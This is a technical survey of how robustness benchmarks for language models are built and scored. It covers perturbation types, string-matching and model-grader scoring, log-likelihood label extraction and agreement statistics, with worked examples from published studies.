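# Benchmark design for evaluating the robustness of open-ended language models

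## What robustness means and how a model's answer is scored

A language model is robust to the extent that the quality of its answers stays the same when its input changes in a way that should not matter, or comes from a new kind of text. A robustness benchmark is a standard test that measures the difference between a model's results on an ordinary set of questions and its results on an altered or newly sourced set. Researchers designed most of these benchmarks for systems that copied a phrase from a passage or chose a label from a list. Current models write free text, so researchers need a way to judge the quality of a written answer before they can compare results.

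For example, one question in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, is about the fallacy of concluding that someone with good qualities cannot have done something bad. The original wording begins "Which of the following fallacies happens when someone concludes". Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, also gave models a version that begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes". The correct answer, "laudatory personality", is the same for both.

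Whether a model counts as robust on this pair depends on three choices: the perturbation (the deliberate change to the input), the score, and the comparison. Most of the changes above imitate typing slips, but "when" has become "which", a real word with a different function, and a benchmark full of such changes would test more than tolerance for bad spelling. Kodavali and Singh also varied how much of the text they changed, altering 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. The score matters because a model that only picks a letter may still choose the right one where its written explanation would have been wrong. The comparison matters because the same kind of typing error had different effects on different exams. Accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as the errors increased. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options, two small Gemma models from Google did better with the errors than on the clean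 text, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, there was no clear trend. Kodavali and Singh suggest that GPQA's difficulty hides the effect of the typing errors. If so, steady accuracy on a hard exam is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that was mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose.

### Three senses of robustness

The most common sense of robustness concerns changes that preserve meaning, so that the right answer and the information needed to find it stay the same. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe the target as prompts that are similar in meaning but different in text. Typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases usually qualify, but not always. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MULTYPO,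 a generator that replaces, inserts, deletes or transposes characters according to real keyboard layouts. It skips all numbers, whether written in digits or words, because changing 15 to 16 would alter the problem itself. Some of Kodavali and Singh's other changes fall outside this sense. When they replace the correct option with "None of these", that becomes the correct answer, so the model is being tested on a different question.

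A misleading addition leaves the question and its correct answer unchanged but adds material that could lead the model to a wrong answer. For example, a tester might ask what year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA after his first retirement, and put a true sentence about Magic Johnson's 1996 comeback before the question. The model has to ignore that sentence, which is a different skill from understanding a misspelled question. Surveys of the field often group misleading additions with changes in wording. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, list both irrelevant context and paraphrasing as forms of sentence-level perturbation. A score averaged over both kinds of change would mix two abilities.

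Testers sometimes search for the input change that does the most harm. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates this worst case from typical behaviour with two measures. Adversarial robustness is one minus the highest risk that any attack in a given family can produce. Stability is how little the distribution of the model's outputs shifts under small changes to the input. A single harmful sentence can make the worst case much worse while barely affecting typical behaviour. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality, since a model that answers "1998" to every wording of the Jordan question is perfectly stable and always wrong.

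The remaining sense is robustness to a new source of text, as when a model that does well on questions about encyclopedia articles is tested on questions about forum posts. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, represents a perturbation as a change from an input X to X + δ, and a new source as a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. Questions from a new source have no matching originals to compare against, so a lower score may be due to harder questions as easily as to poor robustness, unless the benchmark's designers have matched the difficulty.

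### Closed, short-answer and open questions

How to score an answer depends on how many answers would be right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. In a closed question, the model picks from labels or options fixed beforehand. A short-answer question calls for free text but has one right answer, or very few. An open question has many acceptable answers.

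The Jordan question can be a choice among 1993, 1995 and 1998, a blank to fill in, or a request to explain what his return did for the Chicago Bulls. Even the answer to the blank can be worded in several ways, such as "1995", "in 1995" or "the spring of 1995". Chandak and colleagues point out that comparing strings is enough when exactly one response is correct, but that paraphrase makes it hard to list every response that should count.

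These names have different meanings in different publications. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), who draw a similar three-way distinction in their TREvaL study, *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, use "open-ended" for short-answer questions such as the date of Christmas. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, uses the word only for evaluations with many possible correct responses, which is nearly the opposite. Kodavali and Singh use "open-ended generation" for tests in which the model writes freely but a program checks only the form of the text, against a countable instruction such as to give exactly two responses separated by six asterisks. A claim of robustness on "open-ended" tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers scored the answers.

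### Scoring a single answer

Exact match and F1 are string scores, and benchmark designers took them over from extractive question answering, a task in which, as Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, define it, the model must extract a span of text from a given passage. Both scores compare the model's answer with a reference answer, one that the benchmark stores as correct. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. A program normalises both texts by ignoring capitals and dropping punctuation and articles. Exact match is 1 if the answer then equals one of the references and 0 if it does not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the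 reference's words that also occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Where there are several references, the highest F1 counts.

Kamalloo and colleagues list the pair "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" among the correct answers that exact match rejects. If the year is the reference and the sentence is the model's answer, exact match is 0. Without the article "the", the answer has seven words, one of which matches, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1, and F1 is (2/7) / (8/7) = 0.25. If the reference were "March 1995", the wrong answer "March 1994" would get an F1 of 0.5, while the correct sentence would get 0.22.

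String scores tend to miss correct answers, and in a robustness test they can also make a change in style look like a change in correctness. If a typing error in the question made the model reply with the bare year instead of a sentence, exact match would jump from 0 to 1 even though both answers were right. The reverse change in style would look like a sharp drop in accuracy.

In log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, and the tester counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scores an option by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. The options can be the full answer texts, which the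 model scores without seeing the alternatives, or the letters A to D, after a prompt that lists all the texts. A hybrid lists all the texts in the prompt but scores the texts instead of the letters.

The raw sum of token log-probabilities favours short options, because every further token lowers it. For example, a four-character option that is a single token with probability 0.3 scores −1.20, while a ten-character option made of two tokens with probability 0.5 each scores −1.39. A common correction divides each sum by the number of characters, which puts the long option ahead, at −0.14 against −0.30. Another subtracts the log-probability that the option would have without the question, so that a phrase does not score highest merely because it is common. Either correction can change which option counts as the model's answer, even though the model stays the same.

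A benchmark can record either accuracy or the probability of the correct option. Accuracy shows only whether the correct option ranked first. If a perturbation lowers that option's probability from 0.60 to 0.45 and it still ranks first, accuracy doesn't change. If the probability falls from 0.36 to 0.34 and another option has 0.35, the answer is marked wrong. The probability itself changes gradually, so recording it captures both drops. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) runs each of its benchmarks in three versions: one with written answers, one with a choice among options by probability, and one with the probability of the correct answer alone, which gives no accuracy figure.

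Researchers usually check other scores against human judgement. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two of the authors marked 1,490 answers as correct or incorrect without knowing which model had produced an answer or whether it was a reference answer. They could consult a search engine, and a third person judged the cases on which they disagreed.

A model grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that scores or compares answers in a person's place. Its verdict depends on what the tester includes in the prompt. Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt consists of the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and the words "Is candidate correct?" Ho and colleagues added the passage and six worked examples. With a reference answer, the grader has to recognise whether the candidate answer is equivalent, as the Jordan sentence is to "1995". Without one, it has to work out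 the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on competition mathematics problems, where a rule-based program could supply the true verdicts. DeepSeek v3's chance-corrected agreement with that program was 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

Open-ended questions have no single reference answer to give the grader, so testers may give it a rubric (a written list of criteria) or have it choose the better of two answers. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check a grader's judgments against human ones on a representative sample.

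A reward model also stands in for human readers, but it returns only a number. Developers train it on human preferences, typically pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, so that the preferred answer scores higher. It can score open-ended questions because it needs no reference answer. However, its scores have no natural zero point, so a percentage drop in them is hard to interpret.

### Comparing scores

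The usual summary of a perturbation test is the drop in score from original to perturbed inputs. A fall from 80 to 72 is 8 points, or 10% of the original score. Researchers do not always specify which they mean. Kodavali and Singh, for example, report a "10.6% drop in accuracy" for one model without saying whether it is absolute or relative. On four-option questions, where guessing alone scores about 25, the drop can also be measured relative to the score above chance. One of the rescalings that Qian and colleagues examine sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1. On that scale, the fall from 80 to 72 removes 8 of the 55 points above chance, or 14.5%.

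Measuring a drop in score as a share of the clean score can lead to a different conclusion than measuring it in points. Zhao and colleagues report it as a share. With typing errors at a rate of 10%, their smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and their largest lost 3.7%, so they infer that larger models are more robust. But the scores under noise were 21.46 and 59.11, which implies clean scores of about 23.8 and 61.4. The small model therefore lost about 2.4 points and the large one about 2.3. A user who cares how many additional answers go wrong would call them equally robust.

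Percentage changes in a reward model's score are even more doubtful. A fall from 8 to 6 is a 25% drop. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged, but the same fall would then be from 18 to 16, an 11% drop.

An average score can also stay the same while individual answers change. If ten questions out of a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the score drop is zero. Answering the same question correctly under one wording and wrongly under another is called item-level instability. Scores also vary with the randomness of the perturbation. Kodavali and Singh generated their datasets with three random seeds and found average standard deviations on MMLU of between 0.47 and 1.01, so a one-point difference may only reflect which words happened to get typing errors.

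Evaluations often compare several models to find the best, so it matters whether two ways of testing rank them in the same order. Rank correlation measures this. Kendall's tau, a common version, is the share of model pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order oppositely. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, which differed in their training text, under two plausible log-likelihood set-ups and obtained a tau of −0.6, meaning that the two rankings ordered 12 of the 15 pairs oppositely. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under one set-up and last under the other. The set-ups differed in five respects, so the result does not show which of them changed the ranking.

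When two graders mark the same answers, the plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because some agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders each pass 90% of the answers and agree on 90% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass an answer 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they would agree by chance 82% of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Scott's pi, which Chandak and colleagues use for their figures, differs only in estimating chance agreement from the two graders' pooled verdicts.

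Similar percentages can therefore go with very different kappas. Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 86% of the answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model graders with human experts on paired chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, and put the kappa behind "85% agreement" at about 0.48. Chance is probably not the whole reason for the difference, because the 85% figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

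Careful grading can also produce a low kappa. In safety tests, nearly all answers may get the same verdict, and kappa can then be low even though the graders agree on most of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside the corrected measures. Kappa can mislead in a robustness test for the same reason. If a perturbation cut both graders' pass rates from 90% to 50% but they still agreed on 90% of the answers, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.80.

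## Short answers scored by string matching, by people and by models

Several research groups have scored the same set of answers by string matching, by human judgement and with a model grader. Because the answers are the same, any difference in the results comes from the scoring method. These comparisons show how much a model's measured accuracy depends on how it phrases its answers.

### Why string matching suited copied answers

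SQuAD, released in 2016, contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The leading systems at the time copied their answers from the passage. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, describe how such a system predicts where in the passage the answer starts and ends. Because SQuAD's reference answers also come from the passage, a right answer may have a word too many or too few, but it rarely uses different words from the reference. NQ-Open uses real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset but doesn't give the system a passage. Its designers kept only the questions with answers of five tokens or fewer, which also limited the ways to phrase a right answer.

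Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) tested string matching on SQuAD in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. They collected about 23,000 ratings of answers that matched no reference. Raters accepted 55% of the answer-reference pairs, judging that the answer gave at least the same relevant information as the reference and added nothing misleading or superfluous. The effect on the leading systems' scores was modest. Luke, then first on the SQuAD leaderboard, scored 89.8% by exact match, 95.0% by F1 and 96.8% by human judgement. BiDAF, an older system, scored 71.6%, 80.8% and 83.3%. String matching understated accuracy, but all three methods ranked the three systems tested in the same order, so it was still usable for comparing them.

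F1 gave some odd scores even to copied answers. One question asks what, besides many sunny days, is typical of Southern California's weather. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the wrong answer "rain" gets an F1 of 0.67. The answer "0.5–1.4 m" gets zero against the equivalent reference "50–140 cm". The score also depends on how many references the benchmark stores. With one reference per question instead of up to six, Luke's F1 fell from 95.0 to 87.3.

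Bulian and colleagues used their ratings to train BEM, a small classifier that takes the question, the reference and the candidate answer and predicts whether a person would accept the candidate. Its predictions matched people's judgments on 89.7% of new pairs, compared with 82.9% for F1 with the best cut-off. BEM was trained only on copied answers, and in a small experiment they found that it generally accepted written answers that added a specific detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though the detail might be false.

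### When systems began to write their answers

Kamalloo and colleagues compared systems from the period when this arrangement stopped working. They put 301 NQ-Open questions to twelve systems. Ten looked up passages in Wikipedia. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT answering from memory, once with no examples (zero-shot) and once with 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt (few-shot). The sample answers showed the model how short a reply the benchmark expected.

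| Scorer | InstructGPT, zero-shot (%) | InstructGPT, few-shot (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6 | 33.9 | +21.3 |
| F1 | 27.5 | 50.5 | +23.0 |
| BEM | 63.5 | 59.5 | −4.0 |
| InstructGPT as grader | 77.1 | 67.8 | −9.3 |
| People | 71.4 | 75.8 | +4.4 |

The few-shot examples raised InstructGPT's score slightly by human judgement and five times as much by exact match, but lowered it according to the two trained graders. The ranking of the twelve systems also depended on the scoring method. Exact match ranked a retrieval system called EMDR² first and zero-shot InstructGPT last, while people ranked few-shot InstructGPT first and zero-shot joint fourth. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for F1, 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for the InstructGPT grader.

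People accepted 493 answers that matched no reference, and Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these by the cause of the mismatch. In 50.3% of cases, the answer meant the same as a reference, as with "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or contained the reference within a longer explanation. In another 20.6%, the question had several possible answers and the benchmark did not list the one given, such as the United States Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly. Another 15.0% differed from the reference in precision, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date on which the American flag gained its fiftieth star. About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references in the benchmark.

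A grader that recognises paraphrases can correct the first kind of failure. BEM still rejected 217 of the 493 answers, the InstructGPT grader 149 and GPT-4 137. All three had trouble with questions that have several answers, and they did little better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong references. Kamalloo and colleagues also tried pattern matching, which takes less compute, on 444 older questions from CuratedTREC, whose references are patterns that allow for variations in wording. It still scored systems about 10 points lower than people did on average, but it ranked them in the same order, apart from the two InstructGPT settings.

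More tolerant graders also accepted wrong answers. People rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and Kamalloo and colleagues found that 47 of these made claims they could not attribute to any source. The InstructGPT grader accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted nine. These were mostly long, fluent replies. For instance, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT gave a detailed answer about Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. Accepting 30 wrong answers adds 10 percentage points to a score on 301 questions, more than twice the real difference between the two settings.

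### A looser string rule

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, built a larger collection, EVOUNA, from five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. They used exact match only for FiD, a retrieval system that gives short answers. For GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, they used a containment rule, which counts an answer as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it.

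The looser rule, containment, closed much of the gap, leaving string scores 10 to 17 points below human scores on Natural Questions and 7 to 8 points below on TriviaQA. EVOUNA's GPT-3.5 is the same model as Kamalloo and colleagues' InstructGPT, and both studies drew on the same 3,610 questions. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, the model scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. In EVOUNA, it scored 50.7% by containment and 65.5% by human judgment. The studies selected different questions, but the string rule is probably the main reason for the 38-point difference between the two string scores.

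Wang and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that string matching ranks systems very differently from people. The two rankings are identical on TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions only FiD and ChatGPT change places. One of those two systems was scored by exact match and the other by containment, so the difference in scoring rules may have caused the swap.

Their model grader, GPT-3.5, agreed with people less often on long answers than the containment rule did. On Natural Questions, it agreed with people on 93.6% of FiD's answers but only 69.5% of Bing Chat's, which were long and contained extra information. Containment agreed with people on 82.3% of the Bing Chat answers. The grader ranked Bing Chat last of the five systems, while people ranked it first. Telling the grader to ignore background information reduced its agreement on Bing Chat to 65.7%. Telling it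 to reason step by step raised its agreement on Bing Chat to 80.4% but lowered its agreement on FiD's short answers to 90.2%.

Nearly all the mistakes string rules make are rejections of correct answers. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, found that the containment rule accepted only 11 wrong answers in a set of 7,500 answers to questions from five short-answer collections. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people judge 141 answers from two recent models. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

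Human scores can also be too low if the annotators rely on the references. Wang and colleagues' annotators mainly judged whether answers agreed with the references, and they kept some references that were factually wrong. Feng and colleagues asked new annotators to look up the facts for 400 EVOUNA answers without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks as incorrect are correct, and that about 4% of those it marks as correct are incorrect. Model graders that see only the references have the same problem. Giving the grader a short note of facts from Wikipedia, as part of a fixed marking form, lowered its average error from 0.112 to 0.077. However, for answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, a simple comparison with the references was more accurate.

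BEM worked poorly in the same study, giving wrong answers an average score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while model graders with the same references gave them between 0.03 and 0.07. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a benchmark of questions about pictures, had earlier adopted BEM after comparing its grades with an expert's on short answers from human participants. BEM was stricter than the expert in 3% of cases and more lenient in 1%. Both results fit the weakness Bulian and colleagues reported, since written answers contain far more added detail than copied or very short ones.

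### Model graders on extractive benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tested eight generative models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 4,200 questions from four extractive benchmarks. Quoref tests whether a reader can track who or what a passage refers to, DROP requires arithmetic, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining facts from several passages. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

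On DROP, Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.1% by exact match and 60.6% when Qwen 2.5 72B graded the same answers. The choice of scorer also reversed the apparent effect of model size. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 scored lower on DROP than the 7-billion one by exact match (13.9% against 18.1%) but much higher when Qwen 2.5 72B graded the answers (78.3% against 48.5%).

To check the graders, Ho and colleagues labelled 1,288 answers by hand, eight for each of 161 questions. The average correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, with an F1 of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Lowering that threshold to 0.3 raised the correlation only to 0.45. The three model graders averaged 0.65 (Mistral 7B), 0.75 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.85 (Qwen 2.5 72B). Qwen's correlation rose to 0.91 when the prompt left out the passage, which suggests that comparing two short answers rarely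 requires the source text.

The 0.22 figure may exaggerate how poorly exact match performs overall. In the labelled sample, none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched its reference exactly, although 61% did on the full set of Quoref questions. The sample therefore seems to contain unusually many questions on which matching fails. Only one person, an author of the study, labelled each answer, although the two annotators could discuss ambiguous cases. These data therefore don't show how much of the remaining disagreement is grader error and how much reflects labels that a second person would also have disputed.

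Qwen's agreement with the human labels varied by type of answer. The correlation was 0.90 for numbers, 0.86 for names, 0.77 for places and 0.35 for jobs, though only 72 answers were about jobs. People often have several occupations, so an answer can list more or fewer than the reference does. For a question about which profession two film-makers shared, the reference was "actor" and one model's answer was "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The human annotator marked this answer wrong, but Qwen marked it right.

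Ho and colleagues also looked for self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own answers. They counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other graders rejected it, as a share of the answers that failed exact match. The share was 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1% for the three other models tested. They conclude that there is no self-preference on this task, and suggest that a clear reference answer makes it unlikely. The result for the small Llama model is harder to interpret, because a weak grader will sometimes be the only one to accept a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

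More recent graders also do well when they have clear criteria. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol and three annotators marked answers from four frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol itself. The grader agreed with people on 90% to 93% of the answers, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88, and ranked the models in the same order. It overestimated its own rate of complete answers by 2.0 points and the other models' rates by 0.9 to 1.5 points, a difference too small to establish self-preference.

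### When a change of style looks like a loss of accuracy

String matching is still used. *SKIP* (2026), a paper on training models to reason concisely, uses a form of exact match and notes that this method tends to reject correct answers because of their formatting. These errors can distort the score drop in a robustness test if the perturbation also changes the style of the answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first in their original wording and then with typing errors added to them. It gets 80 right both times, but the typing errors make it reply in full sentences more often.

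| | Original questions | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers given as a bare phrase | 60 | 30 |
| Right answers given in a sentence | 20 | 50 |
| Exact-match score | 60 | 30 |

Exact match reports that the model lost half its score, although it lost no correct answers. In general, let a be the share of answers that are right and m the share of right answers that the string rule recognises. Since the rule hardly ever accepts a wrong answer,

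string score ≈ a × m.

If m stays at 0.5 while a falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the score falls from 40 to 30. The relative drop of 25% is correct, but the drop of 10 points is only half the true drop of 20. If m changes, the score can even move in the wrong direction. For example, a perturbation that makes the model terser might raise m from 0.5 to 0.75. With the same fall in a, the score would rise from 40 to 45, although the model had lost a quarter of its correct answers.

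Changing the prompt can change m a great deal. Dividing the exact-match scores that Kamalloo and colleagues report by the human scores gives an m of about 0.18 for InstructGPT with zero-shot prompting and 0.45 with few-shot prompting. None of the studies above perturbed its questions, so they do not show how much typing errors or paraphrases change m in practice.

Differences in style between models can have the same effect. *WANGCHANLION AND WANGCHANX MRC EVAL* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Nonesung and colleagues, 2024) compared three Thai-language models on XQuAD, a translated version of part of SQuAD. The models with shorter answers had higher F1 scores. WangchanLion averaged 5.5 words per answer and scored 45.9, OpenThaiGPT averaged 10.4 words and scored 27.3, and SeaLLM averaged 27.8 words and scored 16.1. But when five annotators judged the models' answers to 100 of the questions, a majority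 marked 80 of SeaLLM's answers correct, compared with 67 of WangchanLion's and 60 of OpenThaiGPT's.

One-sided scoring errors can also reverse other comparisons. Feng and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, to test methods of adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. Adjusted confidence scored 0.239 better than raw confidence when correctness was judged by exact match, but 0.103 worse when human labels were used for the same 141 answers. The reversal was much weaker on a new set of questions, where adjusted confidence scored 0.017 worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

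A tester can guard against a change in m without having people mark every answer. String rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so mostly the rejected answers need rechecking, in both the original and the perturbed set. Ho and colleagues compared rechecking only the rejected answers with grading every answer. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the grader, the scores differed by at most 2.4 points. Marking a random sample of the rejected answers by hand would show whether m had changed.

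### What a short reference leaves unmarked

Better scoring can find a correct answer in a long reply, but a short reference can't be used to check the rest of the reply. When Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the long answers that exact match had missed, they considered only the part that contained the answer. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) includes the condition that "No statements in the answer contradict the gold target" (the reference). For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, the reference is "Malia and Sasha". A reply that gave both names and added a false birthplace would meet this condition, because the reference doesn't mention birthplaces.

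In the Thai comparison, Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues also asked annotators whether each answer contained information that was absent from the passage. The annotators found such information in 45 of SeaLLM's 100 answers and only 5 of WangchanLion's. The additions were not necessarily false, but comparing the answers with the reference could not establish whether they were. The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a grader on the same answers. It identified 94% of the answers that people considered correct but only 56% of the answers with information from outside the passage.

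A robustness test with short references can therefore miss errors caused by changes to the question. For example, a model asked when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA might reply "in 1995" to the original question, but "in 1995, after two seasons of professional football" if the question contained a typing error. The added detail is wrong, because Jordan had been playing baseball. Both replies contain the reference "1995", so the containment rule would accept both, as would a model grader that only looked for the year.

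## Multiple-choice and classification labels applied to models that write

Many robustness benchmarks avoid scoring written answers by using tasks whose answer is a label, such as "positive" or "B", which a program can compare without error. But a model that writes text doesn't produce a label by default, so testers have to choose how to get one, and their choice can change which answer the model appears to have given.

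### Benchmarks built for classifiers

GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2018, consists mainly of tasks with two or three possible labels. A system might have to decide whether a film review is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers such as BERT soon became the leading systems. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text* that fine-tuning gave these models an output layer that could only assign probabilities to the available labels. The label was the only output, so testers had nothing else to check.

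Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the robustness benchmark AdvGLUE from five GLUE tasks. Their 14 attack methods included misspelling important words ("foolish" became "fo01ish"), substituting synonyms, restructuring sentences and adding distracting text. In one example, adding a meaningless web link to the end of a question about the population of the Dutch Republic changed the predictions of all three models they used to develop the attacks.

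Those three models, which were versions of BERT and the similar RoBERTa, also affected which examples entered the benchmark. Wang, Xu and colleagues required most generated examples to fool all three models and still receive the original label from at least four of five annotators. They rejected about 90% of the generated examples. The abstract attributes this to changed meanings and misled annotators, but the paper's breakdown shows that automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to fool the other models or for changing too many words.

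BERT averaged 85.8 on GLUE and 33.7 on AdvGLUE, where it did worse than random guessing on every task. The best model, DeBERTa, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. AdvGLUE consists largely of examples that similar models had got wrong, so BERT's low scores are unsurprising, and the drop is closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary typing error. Of the 4,978 test examples, 747 came from earlier human-written or template-based collections and had no GLUE original to compare with.

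In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the instruction instead of the individual question. An instruction such as "Classify this review as positive or negative" stays the same for a whole dataset, so one altered instruction can affect every answer. They generated 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets, nine of which have fixed labels, and reported each drop in performance as a share of the original score. They first called their benchmark PromptBench, which is now the name of a general evaluation library described in *PromptBench* (2023).

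Replacing words lowered scores by about a third on average, typing errors by about a fifth, and irrelevant additions by 11% to 12%. The average drop was 69% for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is not comparable with the others because Zhu and colleagues did not attack GPT-4 directly, which would have cost too much. They reused the instructions that had lowered ChatGPT's scores, and such instructions generally lowered other models' scores much less.

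For models that write, part of the drop in score may come from a change in style. On classification tasks, an output scores only if it equals the correct label, so a model that judged a review correctly but replied "The reviewer clearly enjoyed it" instead of "positive" would lose the point.

Both sets of scores come from models that developers have long since replaced, but newer benchmarks still use the format. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to prompt changes, uses six multiple-choice collections.

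### Three ways to get a label

Testers can score the log-likelihood of each option's letter or full text, as described earlier, or they can let the model write and then work out which option it chose. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) discuss a question in *Surface Form Competition* that shows how these methods can differ. In the question, a person wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. Suppose a model assigns the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

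| Option | Letter, with all options in the prompt | Full text, with only the question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A. Coffee cup | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| B. Whirlpool bath | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| C. Cup | 0.25 | 0.010 |
| D. Puddle | 0.02 | 0.030 |

The same model can give three different answers to this question, depending on how the tester scores it. If the tester compares the probabilities of the answer letters, the model's answer is C. The tester ignores the other 0.48 of the probability, which belongs to tokens such as "Sure" and "The". If the tester compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, the answer is D. If the tester lets the model write, the model might begin with "Sure" and go on to recommend the whirlpool bath, which is B, the correct answer.

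The full-text method fails here because of what Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. The model may give "bathtub" a probability of 0.6, but "bathtub" is not on the list, and the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath" gets little of the remaining probability. They report that GPT-3, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, preferred "USA" to "Canada", but preferred "Canada" when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

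The length correction described earlier, which divides the log-probability by the number of characters, would rank the correct option first in the invented example. The whirlpool bath would score −0.39 and the puddle −0.58. Holtzman and colleagues proposed the other correction, which discounts phrases that are common regardless of the question. They estimated how common an option is from its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:".

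Which correction works better depends on the benchmark. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% by raw probability, 43.8% with a correction for length in tokens, and 58.0% with the neutral-phrase correction. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the corresponding scores were 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%, so the neutral-phrase correction did worse than raw probability.

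Listing the options in the prompt removes most of the competition, because the model can see which wording to use. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can't have affected an answer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely options, and let M be the total probability of all the options. The choice is safe if

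1 − M < p₁ − p₂.

If the whirlpool bath had probability 0.55 and the puddle 0.35, only 0.10 would be left for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the puddle would reach only 0.45. In the table's full-text column, 0.955 lies outside the options and the top two are only 0.02 apart, so counting synonyms could change which option wins. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt included the options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. They also found that listing the options lowered the accuracy of some models without such training.

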